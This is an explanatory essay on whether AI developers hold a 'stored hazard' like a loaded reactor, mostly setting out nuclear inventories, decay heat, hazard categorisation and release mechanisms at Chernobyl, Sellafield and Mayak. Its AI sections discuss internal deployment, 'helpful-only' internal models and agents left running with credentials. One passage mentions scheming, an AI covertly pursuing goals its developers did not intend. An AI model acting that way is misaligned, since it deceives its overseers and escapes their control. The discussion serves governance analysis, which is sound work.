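# Stored hazard and single-facility catastrophe in nuclear power and AI

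## The question and the terms it needs

A stored hazard is a capacity for harm that exists before any accident and remains when normal operation stops. The clearest example is the core of a nuclear power reactor. After months of running, it contains a large stock of radioactive material, which remains after the operators shut the reactor down. If one failure releases part of it, the result can be a single-facility catastrophe, which is very large harm that starts with a failure at one site, extends beyond that site, and does not depend on wide use of the technology. Politicians, executives and researchers often compare artificial intelligence (AI) with nuclear technology. The factual question here is whether that comparison extends to stored hazard, that is, whether a company that builds powerful AI models keeps anything on its premises that resembles a loaded reactor.

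On 26 April 1986 operators lost control of Unit 4 at the Chernobyl plant in Soviet Ukraine during an engineering test, and steam explosions destroyed the reactor. *Health effects due to radiation from the Chernobyl accident* (UNSCEAR, 2011), an assessment by the United Nations' scientific committee on radiation, ranks the radioactive release as the largest on record from any civilian operation. Three areas of the Soviet Union received enough caesium-137, a long-lived radioactive form of caesium, to be classed as contaminated. They covered 150,000 square kilometres and were home to more than 5 million people. Another 45,000 square kilometres elsewhere in Europe passed the same threshold. *The atlas of cesium-137 contamination of Europe after the Chernobyl accident* (Izrael, De Cort and colleagues, 1996) used a threshold about half as high and found that around 6% of European territory exceeded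 it. More than a fifth of the caesium fell outside Belarus, Russia and Ukraine, and Sweden and Finland each received more than 4% of it.

The area of contaminated land is a poor guide to the number of people injured. UNSCEAR puts the average extra dose in the contaminated areas over twenty years at about that of one hospital CT scan, too little to cause substantial health effects in the general population. But children who drank fresh milk in the first weeks received high doses to the thyroid. Much of the remaining harm was disruption. The authorities evacuated 115,000 people in 1986 and later resettled 220,000 more, and many European countries changed farming practices or took food off the market.

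The number of reactors in service had almost no effect on the contamination. The Soviet Union had fewer than twenty of that design, and the contamination would have been the same if it had owned only one. With most dangerous technologies, the harm depends on how many are in use. Cars kill more than a million people a year because more than a billion of them are on the roads, while a single crash kills only a few. Cigarettes and leaded petrol also did their damage through millions of small exposures, and the first factory to make either posed little danger to neighbouring countries.

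### Hazard, risk, inventory and release

The nuclear industry distinguishes between hazard and risk, which are used interchangeably in ordinary speech. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)'s *Nuclear Safety and Security Glossary* defines a hazard as "the potential for harm or other detriment", regardless of likelihood. Risk also takes likelihood into account. One of the glossary's formulas for it is R = Σ pᵢCᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of scenario i and Cᵢ is a measure of its consequences.

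Suppose one plant has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that kills 10,000 people, and another has a 1 in 10 chance each year of an accident that kills 10. Both have R = 1, or one expected death a year, but the accident at the first plant would kill a thousand times as many people. The IAEA calls adding up scenarios with such different consequences controversial. For AI, a clean safety record is therefore evidence about risk but only weak evidence about hazard, which depends on what could be released if the protections failed.

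AI researchers use a slightly different definition. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a hazard as "any event or activity that has the potential to cause harm". Read strictly, this excludes a tank of radioactive waste, which is neither. It also excludes an idle computer file, though whether such a file can be a hazard should be decided by evidence. The nuclear sense suits the question better because it covers standing conditions.

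An inventory is the amount of hazardous material a facility holds at a given time. The release is what gets out, and the two can differ enormously:

release = inventory × release fraction

A site that holds 100 units of material and loses 1% of them releases as much as a site that holds one unit and loses all of it. Engineers also need to know how the material leaves. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2022) uses "source term" to mean how much radioactivity an accident releases, over what time, and in what chemical and physical form.

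### Radioactivity in a few terms

Reactors run on a chain reaction. Idaho National Laboratory's *Proving the Principle* describes this as a self-sustaining sequence in which a neutron splits an atom, such as uranium, and the split frees enough neutrons to split others. The splitting gives off heat. In a power plant, this heat boils water and the steam drives turbines, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Full-Text Glossary*. Each split also leaves behind lighter atoms. The radioactive ones are fission products, and they include iodine-131 and caesium-137. Halting the chain reaction stops the production of new fission products but doesn't remove those already in the core.

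A becquerel (Bq) is one radioactive decay per second. The half-life T of a substance is the time in which its activity falls by half, and it links activity A to the number of atoms N:

A = N × ln 2 / T

Iodine-131 has a half-life of 8 days and caesium-137 one of 30 years, so for equal numbers of atoms iodine is nearly 1,400 times as active. After 80 days, about a thousandth of the iodine is left, while the caesium has lost 0.5%. Iodine in milk was therefore the emergency in the first weeks, but which land stays mapped as contaminated depends on caesium. UNSCEAR cites a forecast that the contaminated share of Belarus will fall from 23% in 1986 to 10% in 2046.

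The same equation shows how compact the hazard is. Izrael and colleagues estimated that 8 × 10¹⁶ Bq of caesium-137 fell on Europe. With a half-life of 30 years, that activity corresponds to roughly 10²⁶ atoms, or about 25 kilograms.

### What an AI developer holds

An AI model consists largely of its weights, the numbers fixed by training that set how strongly the parts of an artificial neural network act on one another. The developer can store the weights as a file. Unlike caesium, the file can be copied by anyone who has it. A model becomes a usable system when developers add other software to it. In Bengio and colleagues' example, GPT-5 is a model, and ChatGPT is the system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and content processing.

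A training run is the computation that produces or changes a model's weights. It usually begins with pretraining, in which the model predicts how a stretch of text continues and the training program adjusts the weights slightly to make the right continuation more likely. This is repeated over billions or trillions of examples. According to Bengio and colleagues, pretraining takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

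Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining. The model attempts a task, such as writing a program, and a scoring procedure rewards or penalises the attempt, for instance by checking whether the program passes its tests. Training then adjusts the weights to make rewarded behaviour more likely. Pretraining only compares the model's predictions with real text, but during reinforcement learning the model can also run code and operate tools. In that case, the training run contains a working system.

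Such a system is an AI agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses the term for an AI that makes plans to achieve goals, carries out multi-step tasks with uncertain outcomes, and acts on its surroundings "with little to no human oversight". An agent may create files, take actions on the web or delegate work to other agents. It consists of a model plus "scaffolding", the software that connects the model to tools such as a memory, a browser or a computer's controls.

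A developer can use a finished model without releasing it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. Here the term also covers a developer's internal use of a model that is available to the public, because the same weights often serve both purposes. Public release takes two main forms. With an open-weight release, anyone can download the weights. Otherwise, outsiders send requests to a model that stays on the company's computers.

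The version of a model that a company uses internally can differ considerably from the one it releases. Kwon and Casper report that companies often run "helpful-only" models internally, which comply with any request. An internal system may also have permission to edit experimental code or start new training runs. Users complain about a public product, journalists cover it and outsiders test it, whereas regulators learn about an internal system mainly when the company chooses to tell them.

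### Two answers

There are two opposed answers to the question of whether an AI facility resembles a loaded reactor.

1. The use-only answer: AI harm arises only through use. Weights on a disk do nothing. Before anyone gets hurt, a person must ask the model for something dangerous, an organisation must connect it to something important, or a running system must act. No AI facility therefore resembles a loaded reactor, and safeguards belong where people put the technology to use.

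2. The stored-hazard answer: possessing a powerful model, or running it internally, already endangers outsiders. They are exposed to what happens inside the company even if they never touch its products and the company never releases the model.

Kwon and Casper find a version of the use-only answer in AI law, which inherited from product regulation the assumption that "risks emerge from external use". They think the assumption fails for high-stakes internal systems. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the governance of internal deployment, argues that the most advanced future systems will run first inside the companies that develop them, so their benefits and dangers will appear there first. One danger it discusses is scheming, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend.

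Both camps can agree that a file on a disk is inert. They disagree about the further action, meaning the step that a person, an organisation or a running AI system must take before a stored hazard can cause harm. If that step is always a customer's decision, outsiders have a layer of protection that a reactor's neighbours lack, but the protection is much weaker if an agent already working inside the company can take the step by itself, even though a further action is still required. The stored-hazard answer also combines two claims, one of which could be true and the other false, since a model could be harmless in storage and dangerous in operation.

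A walk-away test helps to separate these cases by considering what a facility would do if its staff left and nobody intervened. Reactor engineers use a related quantity, the grace period, which is how long a safety function holds after something goes wrong without action by personnel. The IAEA gives typical values of 20 minutes to 12 hours. A disk of weights in a locked room would sit there indefinitely. It is less obvious what a thousand agents would do if they were left in the middle of their tasks with credentials and an internet connection.

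### What nuclear comparisons have covered so far

Many works already apply nuclear experience to AI, but very few address this question. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain. Some study the 1940s, when scientists tried to keep fission research secret and the United States proposed international control of atomic energy. Others adapt Cold War strategy, including the idea that rival powers could deter one another from racing to superhuman AI by threatening sabotage. A third group debates treaties, inspections and an international agency for AI. The newest works examine domestic safety rules.

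The last group comes closest to power stations. Its recommendations are that developers prove their risks lie below a set threshold, that the law channel liability for a catastrophe to the operator, and that companies report incidents. These are sensible borrowings, and none of them depends on fission products. The group also draws on aviation, medicines and finance.

When the literature discusses physical material, it usually treats uranium as an ingredient. Advanced chips are scarce and necessary for building a powerful model, as enriched uranium is for a bomb, so a government that controls the supply of either can limit who builds the model or the bomb. Hatz notes that the parallel is limited because chips emit no radiation that would help inspectors find them, and because releasing trained weights has no direct nuclear counterpart. Even if the parallel were exact, it would concern who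 can build the technology, whereas a reactor endangers its neighbours because of what accumulates inside it after construction.

Critics of the analogy mostly argue about institutions too. The UN Secretary-General has proposed an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a Nuclear Regulatory Commission for AI. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, reply that AI development is spread across dozens of firms and countries, that no clear line divides peaceful from harmful systems, and that little can stop a model from spreading once its developer has released it openly. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that the nuclear frame distracts from practical rules for particular sectors.

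Other writers compare AI to nuclear disaster in scale but not in mechanism. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, writes that AI resembles nuclear technology "in terms of consequences rather than physics". *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, Stanford University's security research centre, prefers nuclear winter to nuclear war as a model because it expects AI to disrupt global systems through uncertain cascades. In *AI CEOs Worried About Chernobyl-Style Event*, Tangermann relays reporting by The Economist that AI executives fear such an event. He uses "Chernobyl" to mean a disaster bad enough to turn the public against the technology, which a drone strike or a wave of fraud could do without any stored hazard.

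Hatz argues that the analogy can be useful even where the two technologies differ, and for institutions that seems right. Kwon and Casper, for example, point out that American nuclear plants have on-site government inspectors with live access to monitoring data. A country could reasonably want the same at AI companies, regardless of what their buildings contain. But it is harder to decide how strict this oversight should be without knowing what a failure at one of those companies could do to people who never used its products.

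## How one reactor or tank comes to hold so much radioactivity

A reactor loaded with fresh fuel contains almost no fission products, and new uranium fuel is so weakly radioactive that workers can handle it in gloves. The radioactive material that made Chernobyl dangerous built up over more than two years of ordinary operation.

### Build-up in a running core

Fission adds atoms of a given product at a steady rate while the reactor runs at constant power, and decay removes a fixed share of the atoms present each second. Let F be the number of fissions per second and y the yield, which is the average number of atoms of the product that each fission creates, directly or through the decay of other fission products. If N is the number of atoms present and λ = ln 2 / T is the share that decays each second, then

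dN/dt = F × y − λN

For a reactor that starts with none of the product, the activity after a running time t is

A = λN = F × y × (1 − e^(−λt))

The bracketed term rises from zero towards one. After many half-lives, atoms decay as fast as fission creates them, and the activity levels off at F × y. If the reactor has run for only a small part of one half-life, the bracketed term is close to λt and the stock grows in proportion to running time.

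A reactor the size of Chernobyl's Unit 4 produces 3,200 megawatts of heat. One fission releases about 3.2 × 10⁻¹¹ joules, so the core needs 10²⁰ fissions a second. About 2.9% of fissions lead to an atom of iodine-131, so the maximum activity of iodine-131 in the core is 2.9 × 10¹⁸ becquerels (Bq), or 2,900 petabecquerels (PBq). Iodine-131 has a half-life of 8 days, so it reaches half of that maximum in 8 days and 97% in 40, and running the reactor for another year adds practically nothing.

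Caesium-137 has a fission yield of about 6.2% and therefore a ceiling of 6,200 PBq, but because its half-life is 30 years, it would take more than a century to get close. After two years it has reached only 4.5% of the ceiling, or 280 PBq. Each further year at full power adds roughly 140 PBq.

The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency lists 3,200 PBq of iodine-131 and 280 PBq of caesium-137 in the Chernobyl core on the day of the accident. The iodine estimate is about 10% low, partly because plutonium also forms and splits in the fuel, and it yields more iodine-131 than uranium does. The caesium estimate matches exactly, but partly by luck, since the calculation assumes two years of uninterrupted full power. Still, a reactor's power and running time are enough to predict its stock fairly well without knowing its design or how carefully its staff run it.

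By weight, the core held only about 87 kilograms of caesium-137 and 700 grams of iodine-131.

The amount of caesium in a core eventually stops rising because operators replace the fuel. A fuel assembly usually spends a few years in the reactor and then goes to a cooling pond, often nearby on the same site. The caesium goes with it, so the total amount at the power station can keep rising after the amount in the core has levelled off.

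### What remains after shutdown

Shutting the reactor down sets F to zero, but the existing atoms keep decaying at the same rate as before, and operators cannot speed up the decay. A year later, the iodine is gone, but 98% of the caesium remains.

Decay also releases energy, which heats the fuel. Engineers call this decay heat, and a rough textbook approximation, the Way–Wigner formula, gives it as a share of the power P₀ at which the reactor was running:

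P / P₀ ≈ 0.062 × [t^(−0.2) − (t + t₀)^(−0.2)]

Here t is the time since shutdown and t₀ is how long the reactor ran before that, both in seconds. For the 3,200-megawatt core after two years of operation, decay heat is about 6% of full power after one second, or 190 megawatts. After one day it is about 0.5%, or 15 megawatts. After one year the formula gives 0.04%, which is probably somewhat high, so the core gives off about 1 megawatt.

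Activity falls steeply at first because most of it initially comes from short-lived substances. The largest entry in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's Chernobyl inventory is neptunium-239, which forms when uranium absorbs a neutron. The core held 27,000 PBq of it, almost a hundred times the figure for caesium, but its half-life is only 2.4 days, so nearly all of it decays within a month.

One day after shutdown, a core still gives off fifteen megawatts of heat, enough to boil away about 500 tonnes of water a day. A core that has just shut down therefore does badly on the walk-away test unless its designers have provided cooling that works without staff or outside power.

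### Many cores in a few tanks

The amount of caesium in a reactor core depends on the reactor's power and how long the fuel stays in, but reprocessing can gather far more in one place. A reprocessing plant dissolves spent fuel in nitric acid and extracts the plutonium and uranium for possible reuse. The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority, the public body that owns Britain's older nuclear sites, says in its *Mission progress report 2025* (2025) that the process also generates highly radioactive waste containing the fission products. The fuel has usually cooled for years before reprocessing, so its iodine-131 has decayed. The waste still contains the long-lived fission products from many reactors, and evaporation concentrates them further.

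Sellafield, on the coast of north-west England, ran two reprocessing plants that sent this waste, known as highly active liquor, to one building. The building's 21 tanks had a combined volume of 1,550 cubic metres, well under that of an Olympic swimming pool. Amundsen, Brekken and Liland (2003), in *Utslipp av radioaktive stoffer fra Sellafield-anleggene*, a review for Norway's radiation authority, estimated that the tanks held 7 × 10¹⁸ Bq of caesium-137 and 4.8 × 10¹⁸ Bq of strontium-90, another long-lived fission product.

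That is as much caesium as 25 Chernobyl cores contained, and it weighs about two tonnes. Amundsen and colleagues estimated that it was nearly 100 times the amount released in 1986, though the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's release estimate of 85 PBq makes the ratio about 80. Based on their decay energies, the caesium and strontium together gave off about 1.8 megawatts of heat, comparable to a large reactor core a year after shutdown. The operator had to keep cooling water circulating through the tanks at all times.

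The stock has since fallen. The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority's *Waste Stream 2D02 High Level Liquid Waste* (2019) lists 1,236 cubic metres of liquor in April 2019 at 3,530 terabecquerels of caesium-137 per cubic metre, for a total of 4.4 × 10¹⁸ Bq. The next edition, *Waste Stream 2D02 High Level Liquid Waste* (2023), lists 1,060 cubic metres in April 2022 at 2,070 terabecquerels per cubic metre, for a total of 2.2 × 10¹⁸ Bq. The 2022 total is about 70% below the 2003 estimate and equals the caesium-137 in eight Chernobyl cores.

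Radioactive decay accounts for about half of the fall. Over nineteen years, decay alone would have reduced the total from 7 × 10¹⁸ Bq to about 4.5 × 10¹⁸ Bq. The rest is the net effect of staff removing liquor while reprocessing added more. The most recent figure is uncertain by a factor of 1.5 in either direction. The apparent halving between 2019 and 2022 is hard to explain by decay, which would have lowered the total by 7%, or by the 14% drop in volume. Dilute washings from plant clean-up may have replaced concentrated liquor, or the authority may have revised its estimate of the concentration.

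Activity is a better measure of the hazard than volume because it determines both the heat and the amount of radioactivity that could escape. Progress looks much worse by volume alone. Amundsen and colleagues report that British regulators originally wanted no more than 200 cubic metres left by 2015, but the tanks held five times that in 2022.

Staff empty the tanks by vitrification, which turns the liquor into glass. According to Sellafield Ltd's *Key Targets 2025/26* (2025), they evaporate the liquor further, mix it with molten glass and pour the mixture into stainless steel containers, which they weld shut once the glass has set. The caesium stays on the site unless its container goes back to an overseas customer, but glass is much harder to disperse than a tank of acid and does not need pumped cooling water.

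Lower stocks also make the remaining liquor safer. Speakers at a 2013 conference said that about half of the 21 tanks were in use and that the stock had fallen 40% since 2009 (Digges 2013, reporting for the environmental group Bellona). Steven Walker of Sellafield said the tanks no longer held enough heat for the liquor to boil, partly because the operator could now spread hot liquor more evenly among them. In *The British nuclear facility Sellafield and its possible consequences for Norway* (2023), the Norwegian Radiation and Nuclear Safety Authority said it was less worried than in the 1990s because of measures taken at the site.

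The work will take at least another decade. The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority's *Sellafield* page, based on the stock in April 2025, forecasts that Sellafield Ltd will have solidified all the liquor by 2037. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Sellafield* (2026), a July inspection report, cites a target of 2036 for the end of vitrification. The inspector approved of how the company makes decisions about the programme, but the regulator is still judging whether the plan is achievable. One of the three vitrification lines is out of service, and the company wants a schedule that brings it back by the end of the 2028 financial year. The liquor is also getting harder to process, because clean-up washings carry more solids that can block the equipment.

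### Ranking a facility by its stock

Regulators can assess how much radioactive material a facility holds before they assess how well it is protected. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Hazard Categorization of DOE Nuclear Facilities* (2018) applies this approach to the department's own sites, which include national laboratories and weapons plants. An edition for its Office of Nuclear Energy, *Hazard Categorization of DOE Nuclear Facilities* (2025), keeps the same method. The NRC licenses commercial power stations under a separate system.

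The method starts from a threshold quantity for each radioactive substance. The Hazard Category 2 threshold is the amount that, if released, would give a person just under 300 metres away a dose of 1 rem, roughly that of a CT scan. The Category 3 threshold is the amount that would give a dose of 10 rem at 30 metres. The thresholds assume that only part of most materials would become airborne.

Most facilities hold a mixture, so analysts divide the quantity Qᵢ of each substance by its threshold TQᵢ and add up the results:

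sum of ratios = Σ Qᵢ / TQᵢ

A sum of 1 or more puts the facility in the category. The table applies the rule to an imaginary waste store, using the 2025 thresholds in curies (one curie is 3.7 × 10¹⁰ Bq).

| Substance | Category 3 threshold | Category 2 threshold | Amount in the store | Share of Category 2 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium-137 | 61.9 | 20,800 | 10,000 | 0.48 |
| Strontium-90 | 26.5 | 50,700 | 30,000 | 0.59 |
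| Iodine-131 | 1.90 | 809 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | | | | 1.07 |

Neither substance reaches its own threshold, but together they make the store a Category 2 facility. The Chernobyl core, by contrast, held about 360 times the Category 2 threshold for caesium-137 and more than 100,000 times the threshold for iodine-131. The iodine-131 threshold is much lower because iodine-131 escapes easily and concentrates in the thyroid.

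The categories themselves describe how far serious effects could reach:

- Category 3 facilities could cause significant harm only close to the material.
- Category 2 facilities could cause significant harm elsewhere on the site.
- Category 1 facilities could cause significant harm beyond the site boundary.

A facility normally falls outside the scheme if its sum of ratios against the Category 3 thresholds is below 1. A facility with enough plutonium or enriched uranium to risk an accidental chain reaction provisionally falls in Category 2 whatever its sum, unless the nature of the work or the way the material is kept apart rules out such an accident.

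Category 1 covers production, test and research reactors designed for 20 megawatts of heat or more, plus any other facility that a senior official designates. It has no threshold quantity. The department's definition also mentions fission products and experimental capability, but the number it gives is for power. This makes sense given the formula above, because power determines the fission rate and therefore the maximum stock of every fission product. At 20 megawatts, iodine-131 levels off at about 18 PBq, roughly 600 times the Category 2 threshold. Power is a convenient proxy for the stock, much as AI rules use computing thresholds as a proxy for what a model can do.

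Analysts rank a facility by the largest stock of radioactive material it will hold, even if it usually holds less. In the initial ranking, they ignore where the material is and how easily it disperses. A later analysis can account for both, so a store of solid material may end up in a lower category than a tank with the same radioactivity. It can also exclude material in sealed sources or shipping containers that have passed demanding tests and would survive an accident at the facility.

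The later analysis cannot assume that safeguards work. For each event that could start an accident, analysts must work out the consequences "assuming the absence of preventive and mitigative controls". They may dismiss an operating accident if the laws of physics rule it out, but not if the argument relies on a safety feature. They may also dismiss one that would require a long series of unlikely human errors that nobody has a motive to make. The motives they consider do not include intent to cause harm, so the test excludes sabotage. This exclusion matters for any comparison with AI, where deliberate misuse is one of the main concerns.

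### Dividing the stock and keeping less of it

A site's total can overstate what one accident could release. If two buildings each hold 15,000 curies of caesium-137, the sum of ratios is 0.72 for each building and 1.44 for both combined, so the ranking depends on whether one event could affect both. The US rules let operators treat parts of a site as independent segments in the initial ranking if the structures are physically separate and respond independently to an accident. The structures also cannot share a ventilation system or process pipes, and a fire in one must not be able to cause the other to fail.

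Sellafield's tanks show how shared systems can increase the amount of radioactivity that one failure puts at risk. The operator kept one tank empty for every three full ones, so that staff could move the contents of a faulty tank. If about 16 of the 21 tanks were full in 2003, an average full tank held roughly 440 PBq of caesium-137, about one and a half times as much as the Chernobyl reactor core but only a small fraction of the building's total. However, Amundsen and colleagues report that Ireland's radiation authority examined the operator's safety case and found that the tanks' cooling systems were not completely independent. It was therefore unsafe to assume that a loss of cooling would affect only one tank.

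Segmentation doesn't reduce the total amount of dangerous material. The British chemical engineer Trevor Kletz argued for reducing it in a 1978 paper, "What you don't have, can't leak". Four years earlier, an explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England, had killed 28 people after tens of tonnes of hot cyclohexane, a flammable liquid, escaped. He wrote that engineers tended to accept large stocks of dangerous material and add equipment to control them, when they could often redesign the process to need less. Where they couldn't, he recommended using a safer substance or keeping the same one in a less dangerous form. Vitrification is an example of the last option.

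Sellafield has applied the principle to its ordinary chemicals. According to Sellafield Ltd's *Lowering chemical hazards across Sellafield*, the end of reprocessing allowed the site to cut the nitric acid it needs from more than 1,280 tonnes to less than 200. British law ranks chemical sites by the quantities they hold, so the site dropped to the lower tier for major accident hazards and no longer has to produce an off-site emergency plan for chemical accidents. The company argues that the smaller stock has reduced the harm an accident could do to people off-site.

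A chemical company can often reduce the amount of hazardous material it stores by using smaller tanks between production stages, while still making the same product. A reactor operator has less room to do this because a reactor produces fission products in proportion to its heat. The operator could keep less caesium in the core by replacing fuel sooner, but this would put more spent fuel in the pond. The only way to hold less iodine in a core is to run it at lower power. Ten 320-megawatt reactors contain as much iodine-131 in total as one 3,200-megawatt reactor, so building smaller reactors helps only if no single event can damage them all.

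## How stored radioactivity gets out, and how much

The radioactivity stored in a reactor or tank sets an upper limit on what an accident can release, but the release may be a tiny part of it. The reactor cores at Chernobyl and at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania held similar amounts of iodine-131 before their accidents. At Chernobyl, 50 to 60% of it escaped, but when part of the Three Mile Island core melted in 1979, less than one part in three million reached the atmosphere.

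### The five factors

Safety analysts break the release fraction into several smaller fractions that they can estimate separately. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Airborne Release Fractions/Rates and Respirable Fractions for Nonreactor Nuclear Facilities* (1994), a handbook for sites such as laboratories and fuel plants, gives the usual formula for releases to the air:

source term = MAR × DR × ARF × RF × LPF

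- MAR, the material at risk, is the amount of radioactive material that a given accident could act on. A spill may involve only one tank, whereas an earthquake may involve everything in the building.
- DR, the damage ratio, is the share of that material that the accident actually affects.
- ARF, the airborne release fraction, is the share of the affected material that becomes suspended in air.
- RF, the respirable fraction, is the share of the airborne material in particles small enough to breathe in. Analysts usually set the limit at about 10 micrometres.
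- LPF, the leak path factor, is the share that gets past the barriers, such as a container, a room or a filter. If there are several barriers in a row, analysts multiply their factors.

Material at risk (MAR) and damage ratio (DR) overlap. Suppose a building holds 1,000 grams of material and an explosion would leave 600 grams untouched. An analyst can put 1,000 grams at risk with a damage ratio of 0.4, or 400 grams with a damage ratio of 1. Both methods give the same answer, but mixing them gives a wrong one.

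The table applies the formula to an imaginary store that holds 1,000 terabecquerels (TBq), or 1 PBq. The values for powder are only illustrative. For gas, the department recommends assuming that all of it becomes airborne and could be inhaled.

| Accident | MAR (TBq) | DR | ARF | RF | LPF | Source term (TBq) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powder spills, filters work | 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.00025 |
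| Powder spills, air bypasses the filters | 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Gas escapes through an open building | 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |

The stock is the same in every row, but the largest release is four million times the smallest. Because the factors multiply, a single factor close to zero can keep the release small. A thousand terabecquerels of gas will stay contained as long as its vessel is intact, and a block of solid material may release very little even if the building loses its roof.

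A single event can increase several of the factors at once, though, so they are not independent layers of protection. A fire can put material into the air and also damage the barrier meant to contain it. A large explosion can increase all the factors by reaching more of the material, breaking it into finer particles and opening the building.

The respirable fraction matters most when the main danger is inhaling the material as it passes, which is usually the case at the facilities the handbook covers. Caesium on farmland can harm people even if the particles that carried it were too large to inhale. The reactor releases described below therefore include particles of every size, in effect leaving out RF.

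Most values for the airborne release fraction come from experiments in which researchers spilled, burned or blasted small amounts of plutonium, uranium or a substitute, and measured how much the air carried a short distance away. They did not count liquid that only splashed onto nearby surfaces. The department considers the results good to about one significant figure and warns against treating them as "absolute proof of anything".

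### What a release needs besides a stock

Releasing stored radioactive material takes energy. The NRC, in a passage quoted by the U.S. Department of Energy, says that in a power plant this energy comes from the enormous amount of heat in the reactor. At other nuclear facilities it more often comes from an ordinary industrial accident such as a fire, a chemical explosion or a leak. The department concluded that even the worst releases from those facilities would do much less harm than the worst from a commercial power plant or a large chemical plant. However, its handbook does not cover some conditions specific to high-level waste tanks, including how dried salts behave in an accident.

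Unusually, reactor fuel and highly radioactive liquid waste supply some of the energy that drives their own release. If cooling stops for long enough, decay heat can melt the fuel or boil a waste tank dry. To resemble a reactor closely, an AI facility would therefore need both a large stock of something dangerous and something that drives the harm outward. The resemblance would be closer still if the driving force came from the stock itself.

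The material must also be in a form that can travel. Xenon and krypton are gases and leave damaged fuel easily. Iodine and caesium evaporate from overheated fuel, and much of what escapes travels on fine particles. Strontium and plutonium mostly stay in the fuel unless something breaks it into dust.

Radioactive material that escapes from the fuel gets out of the plant only if a barrier also fails. Most Western power reactors stand inside a containment, a strong gas-tight structure that should hold this material.

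The last requirement is wind or water to carry the material away. The formula includes neither, because it covers only the release from the facility. Wind can take fine particles across a continent. Water often carries material less far because much of the material sticks to mud. Cochran, Norris and Suokko (1993) report in *Radioactive Contamination at Chelyabinsk-65, Russia* that 99% of the radioactivity discharged into the Techa River by Mayak, a Soviet plutonium production complex in the southern Urals, settled within 35 kilometres.

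Mayak also had a huge stock of radioactivity that was open to the air, but with only a weak force, the wind, to move it. By 1990, Lake Karachay, a small lake used for liquid waste, had accumulated 98 million curies of caesium-137. This is about 3,600 PBq, or 13 times the caesium in the Chernobyl core. In 1967, after a dry winter and a hot summer, part of the lake bed dried out and wind spread dust from it up to 75 kilometres away. Cochran and colleagues put the release at 600 curies, or 0.02 PBq. *Electron paramagnetic resonance measurements of absorbed dose in teeth*, a study of radiation exposure near Mayak, gives 0.2 PBq. The lake may have held less in 1967 than in 1990, but either estimate is a tiny fraction of a stock of roughly that size.

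The table compares four accidents. Its figures do not all refer to the same substances, so it is more useful for comparing mechanisms than for ranking harm.

| Accident | Stock | Release | Driver | Barrier | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayak, 1957 | 740 PBq of mixed fission products in one tank | About 74 PBq travelled beyond the immediate area | Decay heat, then a chemical explosion | Explosion threw off the concrete lid | About 300 km, within the Soviet Union |
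| Three Mile Island, 1979 | 2,400 PBq of iodine-131 | Less than 0.001 PBq of iodine-131 | Decay heat | Containment held | Very small doses near the plant |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | 3,200 PBq of iodine-131 and 280 PBq of caesium-137 | About 1,760 PBq of iodine-131 and 85 PBq of caesium-137 | Steam explosions, burning graphite and hot fuel | Explosions destroyed the reactor and opened the building | Most of Europe |
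| Fukushima Daiichi, 2011 | Roughly 6,000 PBq of iodine-131 and 700 PBq of caesium-137 in three cores | 100–500 PBq of iodine-131 and 6–20 PBq of caesium-137 | Decay heat and hydrogen explosions | Containments leaked and operators vented gas | Eastern Japan and the Pacific |

### A reactor with no barrier left

The explosions at Chernobyl broke up the fuel and opened the building at almost the same time. Unit 4 had no full containment like those around most Western reactors. It also contained a large amount of graphite, which reactors of that design use to slow neutrons. The graphite caught fire, and the fire and the heat of the fuel kept sending radioactive material into the air for days.

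The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's daily estimates of the iodine-131 release show two peaks. About 700 PBq, or 40% of the total, escaped on the first day, mainly because the explosion had shattered the fuel. The daily release fell to 62 PBq on 1 May, then rose to 130 PBq on 4 and 5 May as the melting core reached high temperatures. It dropped sharply after ten days, and the agency suggests this was because the molten material had burned through the shield beneath the reactor and cooled quickly as it mixed with other debris.

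Even this accident did not release all of the stored radioactivity. Debris studies cited by the agency found that about 47% of the caesium-137 left the fuel, which would be roughly 130 PBq. About 85 ± 26 PBq escaped from the wrecked building. The building's leak path factor was therefore around 0.65, meaning that about a third of the caesium that left the fuel settled inside.

Melting doesn't drive out all the caesium either. According to *The Chornobyl accident revisited, Part II*, an analysis of the material left in the ruins, about 71% of the fuel melted and flowed into the lower parts of the building. The resulting lava still held 35% of its original caesium-137. The analysis also found that little, if any, of the 5,000 tonnes of material that helicopters dropped to smother the fire reached the core shaft. The drops therefore probably did little to keep the caesium in.

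The particles' size strongly affected where they fell. Fuel fragments, typically about 10 micrometres across, carried most of the plutonium and strontium, and the largest particles fell within 100 kilometres. The caesium and iodine travelled mainly on particles smaller than 1 micrometre, which stayed in the air until rain brought them down.

Distance was therefore a poor guide to contamination. Rain on 28 and 29 April created a patch of heavy fallout about 200 kilometres north-east of the reactor, where some villages received 5,000 kilobecquerels of caesium-137 per square metre (kBq/m²), comparable to the worst areas around the plant. Farther away, Upper Austria received an average of 59 kBq/m², whereas Portugal received 0.02.

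Estimates of how much caesium left the Soviet Union vary. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency cites a 1988 UNSCEAR estimate that 31 of 70 PBq fell inside the country, which would put more than half outside it. The later European atlas by Izrael and colleagues put only a little over a fifth of Europe's deposit outside Belarus, Russia and Ukraine. The atlas did not count the oceans or other continents, but that probably does not account for the whole difference. On either estimate, a failure at one reactor left many petabecquerels of caesium in other countries.

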